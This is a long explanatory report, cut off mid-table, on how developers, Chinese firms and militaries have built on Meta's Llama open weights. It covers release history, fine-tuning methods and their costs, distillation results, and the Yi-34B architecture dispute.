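# Llama weights as foundations for other developers' and militaries' models

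## What Meta released, and the ways others can build on it

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta, the company behind Facebook, released between February 2023 and April 2025. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Users could download Llama, run it on their own machines and alter it, whereas people who used OpenAI's ChatGPT sent their questions to a model on OpenAI's computers. Universities, start-ups and large companies built on Llama, and so did Chinese firms, researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), and the armed forces of the United States and its allies. People still dispute whether Meta helped its country's rivals by releasing Llama or only gave them something they could have found elsewhere. The answer depends a good deal on which part of Llama each builder used.

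### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. The architecture is the layout of the layers and operations, without the numbers. The weights determine how the model responds to any input, so anyone who has the weights file and a fairly short program that describes the architecture can run and change the model without its developer's involvement.

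Developers produce the weights mainly in pretraining. They start with random numbers, feed the network text from a very large collection, have it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjust the weights after every batch to make the right prediction more likely. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper by Meta's team, reports that training the largest of the original Llama models took 1.4 trillion tokens and about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors. Costs have risen since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

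Fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. In one brief experiment, Meta's team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter model on examples of instructions and good responses, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. The NTIA, the US agency that advised the White House on open-weight models, judges that customising a model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one, and expects the gap to widen. Someone who downloads the weights therefore avoids most of the expense of building a model.

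A developer also cannot take the file back. A company that offers its model through a website can change or withdraw it, but it has no control over copies on other people's disks. If a download site deletes a model, users pass it on by other means. The French company Mistral published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down. Third parties also publish converted copies. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a converted version of Meta's newest open-weight model, would remain online if Meta deleted the original. Very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, the NTIA observes, and legal demands are more likely to work there than against a hobbyist's computer. Such demands do little to restrain a state with its own data centres.

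### The releases, 2023 to 2026

When Meta first announced Llama, on 24 February 2023, it offered the model only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). The model came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta would grant access case by case, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research.

Access stayed limited to approved researchers for a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described the model as the most powerful then open to the public. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended the release strategy. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. In June, Senators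 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, arguing that Meta should have foreseen the spread (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to stop the files spreading further.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts how, six weeks later, Meta stopped trying to contain its models through takedowns and opened the weights of Llama 2 for download on 18 July 2023. From then on, Meta published versions fine-tuned to follow instructions alongside the base models, from which a builder normally starts, as Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)* notes. Llama 3 came in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, with a largest version of 405 billion parameters. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the last of the line. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta later admitted raising some of Llama 4's published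 test scores with specially tuned versions it never released, so the scores are a poor guide to what builders received.

A year later, in April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, and the model worked mainly inside Meta's own products. In August Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported. Meta released those weights on 15 October. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. The claim in the title covers only US models. *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the model scored 39 on an index from the testing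 firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of several Western open-weight models but behind two Chinese ones, GLM 5.5 and Kimi K3. Meta keeps its strongest system, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

| Release | What Meta published | What Meta withheld |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Weights (approved researchers only, until the leak), code to run the model, detailed paper | The assembled training data, the full training code |
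| Llama 2, July 2023 | Weights for download, code to run the model, paper | Training data, full training code |
| Llama 3 and 3.1, April and July 2024 | Weights, code to run the models, long paper with 3.1 | Training data, full training code |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Weights of two models, code to run them, model cards (short technical summaries) | Training data, full training code, the largest model of the series |
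| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Access through Meta's products | Weights, training data, training code |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Weights, model code, fine-tuning tools, model card, account of the test methods | Training data, pretraining code |

The right-hand column hardly changes. Outsiders could never repeat one of Meta's training runs exactly, though the first paper came closest to making that possible. Touvron and colleagues used only public sources and listed their shares: 67% from the web archive CommonCrawl, 15% from a cleaned version of the same archive, and the rest from program code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. They also described their filters, including a classifier that kept web pages similar to those Wikipedia cites. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces ready-made software for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open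 but doesn't explain how to pretrain such a model.

### Four things a builder can take

Of everything Meta released, the weights save a builder the most work, because they are the product of both the final training run and the larger effort that led up to it. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the first LLaMA models took about 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. Training the four published models used 777 of those, and the remaining 70% or so presumably went to experiments and runs that Meta abandoned. A builder with the weights still has to collect specialised examples, fine-tune, test, and find hardware, and the new model inherits the base model's gaps in language and knowledge. A model made by changing another model's weights is called a derivative. One example is ChatBIT, a military question-answering model that PLA-linked researchers made from a LLaMA model.

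Copying only the architecture saves much less. The builder gets a layout known to train stably at a given size (the largest LLaMA has 80 layers) and can use the software others have written for it. More such software became available as Llama grew popular, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described Llama's framework as quickly becoming an industry standard. But an architecture without weights has no trained capabilities, so the builder must gather its own data and pay for all of pretraining. The Chinese company 01.AI did this for Yi-34B, which has Llama's layout but its own weights.

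Meta took much of that layout from earlier work. Touvron and colleagues started from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and credit each of their main changes to an earlier model. The way of keeping signals stable between layers came from GPT-3, the function inside each unit from Google's PaLM, and the method of marking word order from GPT-NeoX, an open model built by volunteers. All three techniques were public before February 2023. The designers of a rival model that resembles Llama may therefore have taken the particular combination, and the evidence that it works, from Meta, but they could have found every component in the same papers that Meta's team read.

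Know-how is knowledge of how to build models well, including which data to keep, how long to train, what settings to use, and how to stop a run on thousands of processors from failing. It mostly saves a builder from wasted experiments. Meta's own team, for example, began from rules that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022 for dividing a computing budget between a model's size and the amount of training text. Under those rules, a model of 10 billion parameters should be trained on about 200 billion tokens. Meta's team found that a 7-billion-parameter model kept improving after a trillion tokens and published the finding, so anyone who wanted a small model that was cheap to run now knew to train it for much longer. The reader of such a paper still needs the data, the processors and the engineers. Papers also leave out a good deal that people learn only by working with a model. This makes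 the weights and the know-how hard to separate, because a team that fine-tunes somebody else's model and studies its workings gets practice that it can later use on its own.

The fourth thing a builder can take from a model is its outputs. In distillation, a builder trains one model on answers written by another. This saves the labour of writing examples by hand and passes on some of the first model's skill, but the builder still needs a base model or a pretraining run to apply it to. Stanford's Alpaca, a chatbot from March 2023, used both weights and outputs. Its makers fine-tuned LLaMA's weights on answers written by an OpenAI model whose own weights were unpublished. Closed models can therefore be distilled too, and Ars Technica reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Open weights make distillation easier still, since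 the builder can generate unlimited text on its own computers and no company can close its account.

### Substitution, acceleration and the next-best base

It is usually easy to establish that a builder used Llama, but harder to establish what the builder would have done without it. Three terms help describe the possibilities. The next-best base is the best other model the builder could have used at the same date if Meta had not released Llama. Substitution means that a release changes which base a builder uses, but not what the builder achieves or when. Acceleration means that the release lets the builder reach a given capability sooner than it otherwise would have.

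The best alternative to Llama as a base model depends on the date and the task. In February 2023, the strongest freely downloadable alternative in Touvron and colleagues' MMLU comparison was Flan-T5-XXL, which Google had already fine-tuned on instructions. It scored 55.1%, against 63.4% for the largest LLaMA. That gap is large enough that LLaMA could have sped up work requiring the abilities MMLU measures, but it might have made no noticeable difference to a developer sorting short messages by topic.

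Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple model of this reasoning. If a developer withholds its weights, each outside group finds an adequate substitute at a random moment, at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The rate covers every route open to the group: building its own model, theft, distillation, or a competitor's release. If the capability is worth q to the group, publishing the weights adds q·e^(−λt) to what the group could expect to have at time t anyway. With λ at 0.95, Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries, the average wait is about 1.05 years, and publication adds 39% of the full value at one year and 6% at three. The rates are illustrative and nobody has measured them, but the model is useful for showing that withholding delays only groups that lack other routes. A well-funded military laboratory probably has more of these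 routes than a small company does.

Commey takes λ as given, which is reasonable for a single decision about a finished model but may not be for a series of releases. In an invented example, a rival's rate would have been 0.5 if Meta had never published anything, but it rose to 0.95 because the rival's engineers practised on Llama and other companies built open models with Llama's help. A developer deciding today sees 0.95 and concludes that withholding would gain about a year, although withholding from the start would have gained two.

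How much Llama helped rival developers matters to the case for withholding weights. A developer that releases its weights because it expects rivals to release similar ones anyway assumes that its own earlier releases did not help those rivals. Meta's current case for openness rests largely on competition with rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026 treats American open models as critical to challenging the Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) describes Chinese developers as dominant in open-weight models over the past couple of years. If those developers would have reached the same point without Llama, their success is a fair reason to think that withholding weights achieves little. But if Llama helped them get there sooner, Meta's policy of releasing weights is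 partly responsible for the success now used to justify it.

Governments and expert bodies mostly assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The NTIA counts only what future open weights would add to those already in circulation. That is sensible for deciding on the next release, and the agency warns that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to publish one more. But the baseline includes every earlier release and whatever was built on it, so the test does not capture the total risk, which can be large even when each release seems to add little.

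Meta's 2023 LLaMA paper ends with the hope that releasing the models to the research community would "accelerate the development of large language models". That hope is not evidence that the release did so, let alone that it did so for any particular rival. A developer can build on Llama and also be sped up by it, but either can happen without the other. A military institute that fine-tuned a LLaMA model may have had another base within reach, and so gained almost nothing. A company may have learned from Llama how to train its own models a few months earlier without publishing a derivative, in which case a count of derivatives would leave it out.

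## Adapting the weights: methods, costs and results

People who download Llama's weights usually want a model that answers in a certain form, handles a specialised vocabulary or works in another language, and several methods of further training can produce one. The cheapest cost tens of dollars in computing, while the most ambitious take more computing than Meta used to pretrain its first 13-billion-parameter model. The cheap methods work because nearly all of the adapted model's ability is already in the original weights, so a weak base model tends to produce a weak adapted model.

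### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. It works like pretraining, except that the training text consists of prompts paired with good answers. Training usually ignores how well the model predicts the prompt, because the aim is to teach it to answer.

This takes much more memory than running the model does. The usual training algorithm, Adam, also stores the latest correction to every weight and two running averages of past corrections. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the requirement at 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion parameters. That would fill 15 of the 80-gigabyte processors Meta used to train LLaMA.

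Hu and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to bring this down. A language model stores most of its weights in matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), and each layer multiplies its input x by such a matrix W. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices B and A. The layer's output h becomes:

h = Wx + BAx

The adapted matrix is therefore W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The builder chooses r, the rank, and keeps it small. BA has the same shape as W, but the program trains only r × (d + k) numbers to produce it. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the base model.

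In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, many weight matrices measure 5,120 by 5,120. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 26.2 million numbers in each. At rank 8, LoRA instead trains 8 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 81,920 numbers per matrix, about 0.3% as many. The extra memory used by the Adam optimizer shrinks in proportion. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) puts it at three times the number of LoRA parameters, regardless of the base model's size.

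For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file that held the adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a builder could store a base model and a hundred adaptations of it in little more space than the base model alone. After training, the builder can add BA into W, and the derivative then runs as fast as the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found a surge in the popularity of organisations that compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models.

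LoRA seems to lose little quality on narrow tasks. Hu and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 91.3 with LoRA and 91.1 with full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They suggest this is because adapting a model to a task requires only a simple, low-rank change to its weights. This explanation is less convincing for large changes such as learning a new language, and they accept that harder tasks need more trained parameters.

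### Training on preferences and checked answers

Imitating example answers doesn't teach a model which of two plausible answers is better, so developers often continue with preference training. In the original form, people compare answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes those with high predicted ratings more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

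Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. The builder supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. DPO is simpler to run and needs less computing power because the model writes no new answers during training. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that researchers in China's military and security sectors have used both LoRA and DPO on Llama.

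In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, so the builder needs no human ratings. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 in this way to reason at length before answering. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i receives a reward r_i, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates how far each answer stands above or below its group:

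A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can therefore strengthen only what the model sometimes does right. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) respond by dropping the questions a model always gets wrong before they train it. For one set of puzzles they had to drop their smaller models instead, because these never found a correct answer in 16 attempts.

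### What adaptation costs

Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, according to a common rule of thumb. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the program works backwards from the error to calculate the corrections.

Meta pretrained LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, which by this rule took 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 7.8 × 10²² operations. Suppose a developer then fine-tunes the model on 100,000 dialogues averaging 500 tokens and goes through the set three times. The model processes 150 million tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 1/6,700 of the pretraining total.

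| | Pretraining LLaMA-13B | Fine-tuning it on 100,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 1 trillion | 150 million |
| Operations | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Hours on one A100 processor | 135,168 (Meta's figure) | About 20 (scaled down) |
| Cost at $2 an hour | About $270,000 | About $40 |

The hours that Touvron and colleagues report for LLaMA-13B fit the rule well. They imply that each processor performed about 160 trillion operations per second, around half its rated maximum, which is plausible for a well-run job. The $2 price comes from Guo and colleagues, who assume it for an hour on a newer Nvidia chip.

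LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces memory use. Every token still has to pass through the fixed weights, so LoRA avoids only the calculation of corrections to those weights, which is about a third of the arithmetic. Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per processor with LoRA and 32.5 without it, which shortens training by about a quarter.

A finished product would cost more than forty dollars, because that figure leaves out collecting dialogues, testing the model and any training runs that fail.

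### Vicuna-13B and its 90%

In March 2023, weeks after the LLaMA leak, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on the website ShareGPT. They called the result Vicuna-13B and reported that the training cost about $300. That is several times the $40 estimated above, probably because the conversations were much longer than 500 tokens and small training runs use their processors less efficiently.

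The group claimed in the title of its announcement that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. It had put 80 questions to both chatbots and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, score each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was about 90% of ChatGPT's. An asterisk in the title led to a warning that this was not a scientific evaluation, but others repeated the figure without the warning. Cheung gives it as roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, confusing the model that scored the answers with ChatGPT.

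The same group's follow-up, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), found that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That supports using GPT-4 in place of human raters, but people can mistake a fluent answer for a correct one, so a high score may not mean that a model's answers are correct. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) studied models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers and found that crowd workers had trouble telling their answers from ChatGPT's. The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style and its habit of following instructions, but they did worse on factual accuracy, programming and problem solving.

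*JudgeBench* (2024) tested model judges on pairs of answers in which one was objectively right. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, picked the right answer 56.57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Vicuna's 90% is therefore decent evidence that its answers read like ChatGPT's, but poor evidence that they were correct as often. This also matters for ChatBIT, whose makers compared it with Vicuna-13B.

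### Teaching Llama Chinese

Training on dialogues alone can't do much for a language that the base model barely knows. Developers usually continue pretraining first, training the model to predict the next token in raw text in the new language. Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, did this for Chinese within weeks of LLaMA's release and published the models and training scripts.

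LLaMA's training text was mostly English, with a small share of other European languages and little Chinese. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. The tokenizer split each of the rest into three or four bytes, with one token per byte. This slowed processing and reduced the amount of Chinese text the model could handle at once. The same bytes also appear in the characters of other languages, so the model had difficulty learning what they meant.

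Cui and colleagues first built a Chinese vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and merged it with LLaMA's, which gave 49,953 tokens after they removed the overlap. A sample sentence of 28 characters took 35 tokens with the old vocabulary and 16 with the new one. A model has two tables with a row of numbers for each token, one for reading text and one for producing it. Cui and colleagues added the new rows at the end of both tables, so the rows for the old tokens kept their trained values.

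They then continued pretraining on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, or 120 gigabytes for the Plus versions, using up to 48 mid-range Nvidia processors. They applied LoRA to the layers but trained the two vocabulary tables in full. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they trained 4.1% of the parameters, nearly all of them in those tables, which hold about 512 million. Adding a new vocabulary therefore meant training more than ten times as many parameters as the 0.3% trained with plain LoRA, though most of the base model still stayed unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models on two to four million instructions with answers and called the results Chinese Alpaca.

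C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam in 52 subjects, shows what each stage added. The scores below are percentages on the test set, with no worked examples in the prompt, and guessing would score 25%.

| Stage | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 28.5 | 32.4 |
| After pretraining on 20 GB of Chinese | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| After instruction fine-tuning as well | 36.7 | 41.6 |
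| Plus version: 120 GB of Chinese, more instructions | 41.5 | Not tested |

Training on Chinese text alone hardly changed the scores. Scores rose once the models were also trained to follow instructions, and only then did the larger amount of Chinese text seem to help. Even that is uncertain, because the Plus version was also trained on more instructions. After both kinds of training, the 13-billion-parameter model scored higher than the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA (33.4). But it scored well below ChatGPT (54.4) and only slightly above ChatGLM-6B (38.9), a Chinese model less than half its size. For Chinese exam questions at least, a Chinese developer in mid-2023 gained little by starting from Llama.

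Training a smaller model on more Chinese text improved its writing but did not give it a larger model's ability to reason. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score three of their models and corrected its marks by hand where necessary. The 33-billion-parameter model, which had seen a sixth as much Chinese as the 13-billion-parameter Plus model, scored lower on writing letters and articles (79.0 against 86.5) but much higher on numerical reasoning (84.5 against 61.5) and programming (84.0 against 67.5). Cui and colleagues suggest that these skills came from the original LLaMA, since they depend relatively little on language.

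### Distilling R1 into Llama

DeepSeek's January 2025 experiment is the best evidence for the opposite view, that fine-tuning can add a good deal of ability. Guo and colleagues used R1 to produce most of a set of 804,745 examples, almost half of them in mathematics and about a quarter in programming. For each of the roughly 600,000 reasoning questions, they sampled several answers and kept only correct ones, with R1's working included. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, ten times the length of the dialogues in the cost calculation above.

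They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Training went through this collection two or three times and left out reinforcement learning. By the rule of thumb, fine-tuning the larger model took about 4 to 5 × 10²¹ operations, several hundred times as many as the dialogue example but about a twentieth of what LLaMA-13B's pretraining took.

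DeepSeek published no scores for the Llama models before distillation. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 73.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. DeepSeek measured 94.5% after distillation. The two companies may have tested differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fall in wrong answers from 26% to under 6%. There is no comparable earlier score for the 8-billion-parameter model. A base model without instruction tuning often fails to answer in the required format, so its score would partly reflect formatting errors. For scale, the distilled 8-billion-parameter model solved 50.4% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%.

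Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen models, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same examples. The results come close to a direct test of whether Qwen could replace Llama.

| Test | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 50.4 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 89.1 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 49.0 | 49.1 | 65.2 | 62.1 |
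| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 39.6 | 37.6 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1205 | 1189 | 1633 | 1691 |

The Llama and Qwen derivatives perform almost equally well, although the larger Qwen model has less than half as many parameters as the larger Llama model. A developer who wanted a reasoning model in January 2025 would have lost almost nothing without Llama. This result applies only to that date and these subjects, and the smaller Qwen model had the advantage of extra pretraining in mathematics.

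A separate experiment suggests that training on the stronger model's worked answers helped more than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. But distillation requires someone to build a stronger model first. Guo and colleagues estimate that making the examples cost about $10,000 in computing and that training R1 cost about $294,000 in all, on top of the far larger cost of DeepSeek's base model.

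### How far the base model limits the derivative

Fine-tuning reliably teaches a model format, tone, specialised terms and instruction-following. The base model has usually been trained on the relevant material already, and a modest number of examples teaches it which kind of text the developer wants. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* concluded in 2023 that factual knowledge and problem solving came mainly from the base model. The success of Llama models fine-tuned on R1's outputs seems at first to refute that.

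One difference is that the chatbots of 2023 mostly learned from finished answers, whereas R1's examples spell out every step. Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on a Llama 3.2 base model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on full reasoning and another on final solutions to the same questions, then trained both by reinforcement learning with very few questions or unreliable rewards. Only the copy fine-tuned on full reasoning carried its improvement over to new problems.

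The gains are also narrower than the mathematics scores suggest. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, which scored 87 on MATH-500 but 46.3 on following instructions and 0.7 on answering questions about a passage. The last score was probably so low because the model answered in the wrong form, not because it couldn't read. Still, a developer who wanted a general assistant would have had to fix that. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), which also tested Qwen models, found that training in mathematics carried over only weakly to tasks without reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning improved some of those skills and damaged others, while reinforcement learning kept them more balanced.

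Llama's limits show most clearly when a developer tries reinforcement learning without a teacher's examples. *OctoThinker* (2025) applied the same training to 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen base models. Qwen improved substantially across a range of mathematics tests, while Llama gained very little and got worse on one of them. Llama tended to open with an empty answer box and then repeat itself until it ran out of space. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), reinforcement learning applied directly to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model did significantly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so the researchers fine-tuned first and used reinforcement learning afterwards.

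Rahman and colleagues measured the gap by training models on just eight mathematics problems and recording how much their MATH-500 scores had improved by the time they had nearly mastered those eight. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 32.1 points in 170 steps, while a Llama model twice its size gained 10.8 points in 55 steps. Llama appeared to memorise the answers, often with reasoning that didn't support them.

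Pretraining seems to be why Llama and Qwen respond differently to reinforcement learning. After Rahman and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical text, it responded much as Qwen did, and the best results came from combining that text with examples of full reasoning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also supports this explanation. Its researchers started a base model's answer with a few well-chosen words and in several cases matched the gains from reinforcement learning without any training, so much of what reinforcement learning appeared to teach must already have been in the base model. None of the range of openings they tried worked for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers caution that longer, multi-stage training may add abilities that no such cue can draw out.

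Developers can therefore overcome the limits of a base model, but the computation required approaches that of pretraining. Alibaba trained the mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 on another trillion tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter version, that comes to about 4.2 × 10²² operations, more than half of what Meta used to train LLaMA-13B.

### Llama derivatives in 2026

Nvidia took this expensive route further than most with its Llama-Nemotron models. The largest began as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which Nvidia reduced to 253 billion by searching for replacement layers that need less computing. It then trained the smaller model on 65 billion tokens to imitate the original and continued pretraining on 88 billion more. Those two steps took about three times as much computing as pretraining LLaMA-13B. Nvidia then fine-tuned the model, using DeepSeek-R1 to generate much of the reasoning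 data, and applied large-scale reinforcement learning. *Llama-Nemotron* reports that the result outperformed R1 and that Artificial Analysis ranked it as the most intelligent open model in April 2025.

That was probably the high point for Llama derivatives. Meta released no Llama models after that month, and newer models have long since overtaken both the Llama bases and R1, the model used to train the best derivatives. MATH-500, one of the seven tests behind the April 2025 ranking, is now too easy to distinguish strong models, since the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama had already scored 94.5%. The derivatives also lack training for the long tasks with software tools that current models perform. Guo and colleagues listed tool use and software engineering among R1's weaknesses, and nearly all of their training examples were single exchanges.

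Researchers still use the smaller derivatives, which are well documented and run on modest hardware. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (July 2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron on 64 A100 processors. But a builder who wants the most capable derivative now has much better starting points in GLM 5.5, Kimi K3 and Meta's own Muse Spark Open. Switching to one of them means repeating the fine-tuning, but the builder can reuse the training examples, as DeepSeek did when it trained Qwen and Llama on the same set.

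## Using Llama's design without its weights: Yi-34B and other Chinese models

A developer who takes only Llama's architecture must still pretrain the model from scratch. The resulting model isn't a derivative, but it can look like one to outsiders. The best-known dispute over such a model concerns Yi-34B, which the Beijing start-up 01.AI released in early November 2023. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and technologist, founded the company that year.

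### Two renamed tensors

Yi-34B soon reached the top of a leaderboard for open models. On its discussion page at Hugging Face, a user called ehartford thanked 01.AI and pointed out that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture except for the names of two tensors. Tensors are blocks of numbers in the weights file, and programs find them by name. Llama's were named "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm", while Yi's were named "ln1" and "ln2". Ehartford wanted the Llama names restored so that the large amount of software written for Llama could run Yi without changes.

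01.AI told Chinese news outlets that its design was based on the proven structure of GPT, a description that fits almost every language model (TechNode, 2023). On 14 November Richard Lin, the company's open-source director, replied in the thread. He apologised and agreed to restore the names, explaining that engineers had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back. The company also denied trying to hide the model's source, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. Outsiders can't check that account, but changing two names in an otherwise identical layout would have done little to hide the source.

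Some users in the thread argued that adopting Llama's format would bring Yi under Meta's licence. A Hugging Face employee answered that Hugging Face's own code for running Llama models was not subject to that licence. Meanwhile, chargoddard published *Yi-34B-Llama*, a copy of the model with the tensors renamed. 01.AI later made the same change in its own files, and the history of *Yi-34B* lists it as "compatible with Llama". In *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, JosephusCheung asked whether this made Yi a derivative of Llama. 01.AI replied that it had used the Llama architecture but that Yi was not a derivative.

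### The New York Times article and EleutherAI's reply

The dispute reached a much larger audience three months later, when The New York Times published *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist* on 21 February. Mozur, Liu and Metz (2024) wrote that some of the technology in 01.AI's system had come from LLaMA, and that the company had built on Meta's technology by "training its system with new data". They presented 01.AI as typical of a Chinese industry that relied almost entirely on American systems. Semafor reported that researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave China's premier a similar warning.

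Some of the technology did come from LLaMA, but readers could take the phrase about new data to mean that 01.AI had continued training Meta's weights. Lee told the newspaper that his company had built on LLaMA "like most other A.I. companies" but had trained its model from scratch, and the article contains no evidence against that. It also quotes an investor, Jenny Xiao, who said that many Chinese firms used fine-tuned versions of Western models. Those firms depended on other developers' weights, so their case differs from 01.AI's.

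EleutherAI, a research group that has built several open models, published a rebuttal arguing that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face thread, that Meta had invented none of Llama 2's changes to the original 2017 transformer, and that language models differ mainly because of their training data. The group concluded that Yi-34B was no more "built on" Llama 2 than on other language models, including Google's PaLM, whose weights Google never released.

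The group is right about the thread, in which ehartford asked for two new names and made no claim about the weights. Its history of the design is also largely accurate. The table lists the four elements at issue. Two involve attention, the operation a model uses to draw on earlier tokens while processing the current one.

| Element | What it does | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Computes two versions of a layer's signal and multiplies them, so that one controls how much of the other passes through | Noam Shazeer at Google, 2020 |
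| Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) | Rotate the numbers used in attention by an angle that depends on each token's position, which tells the model how far apart two tokens are | Researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, 2021 |
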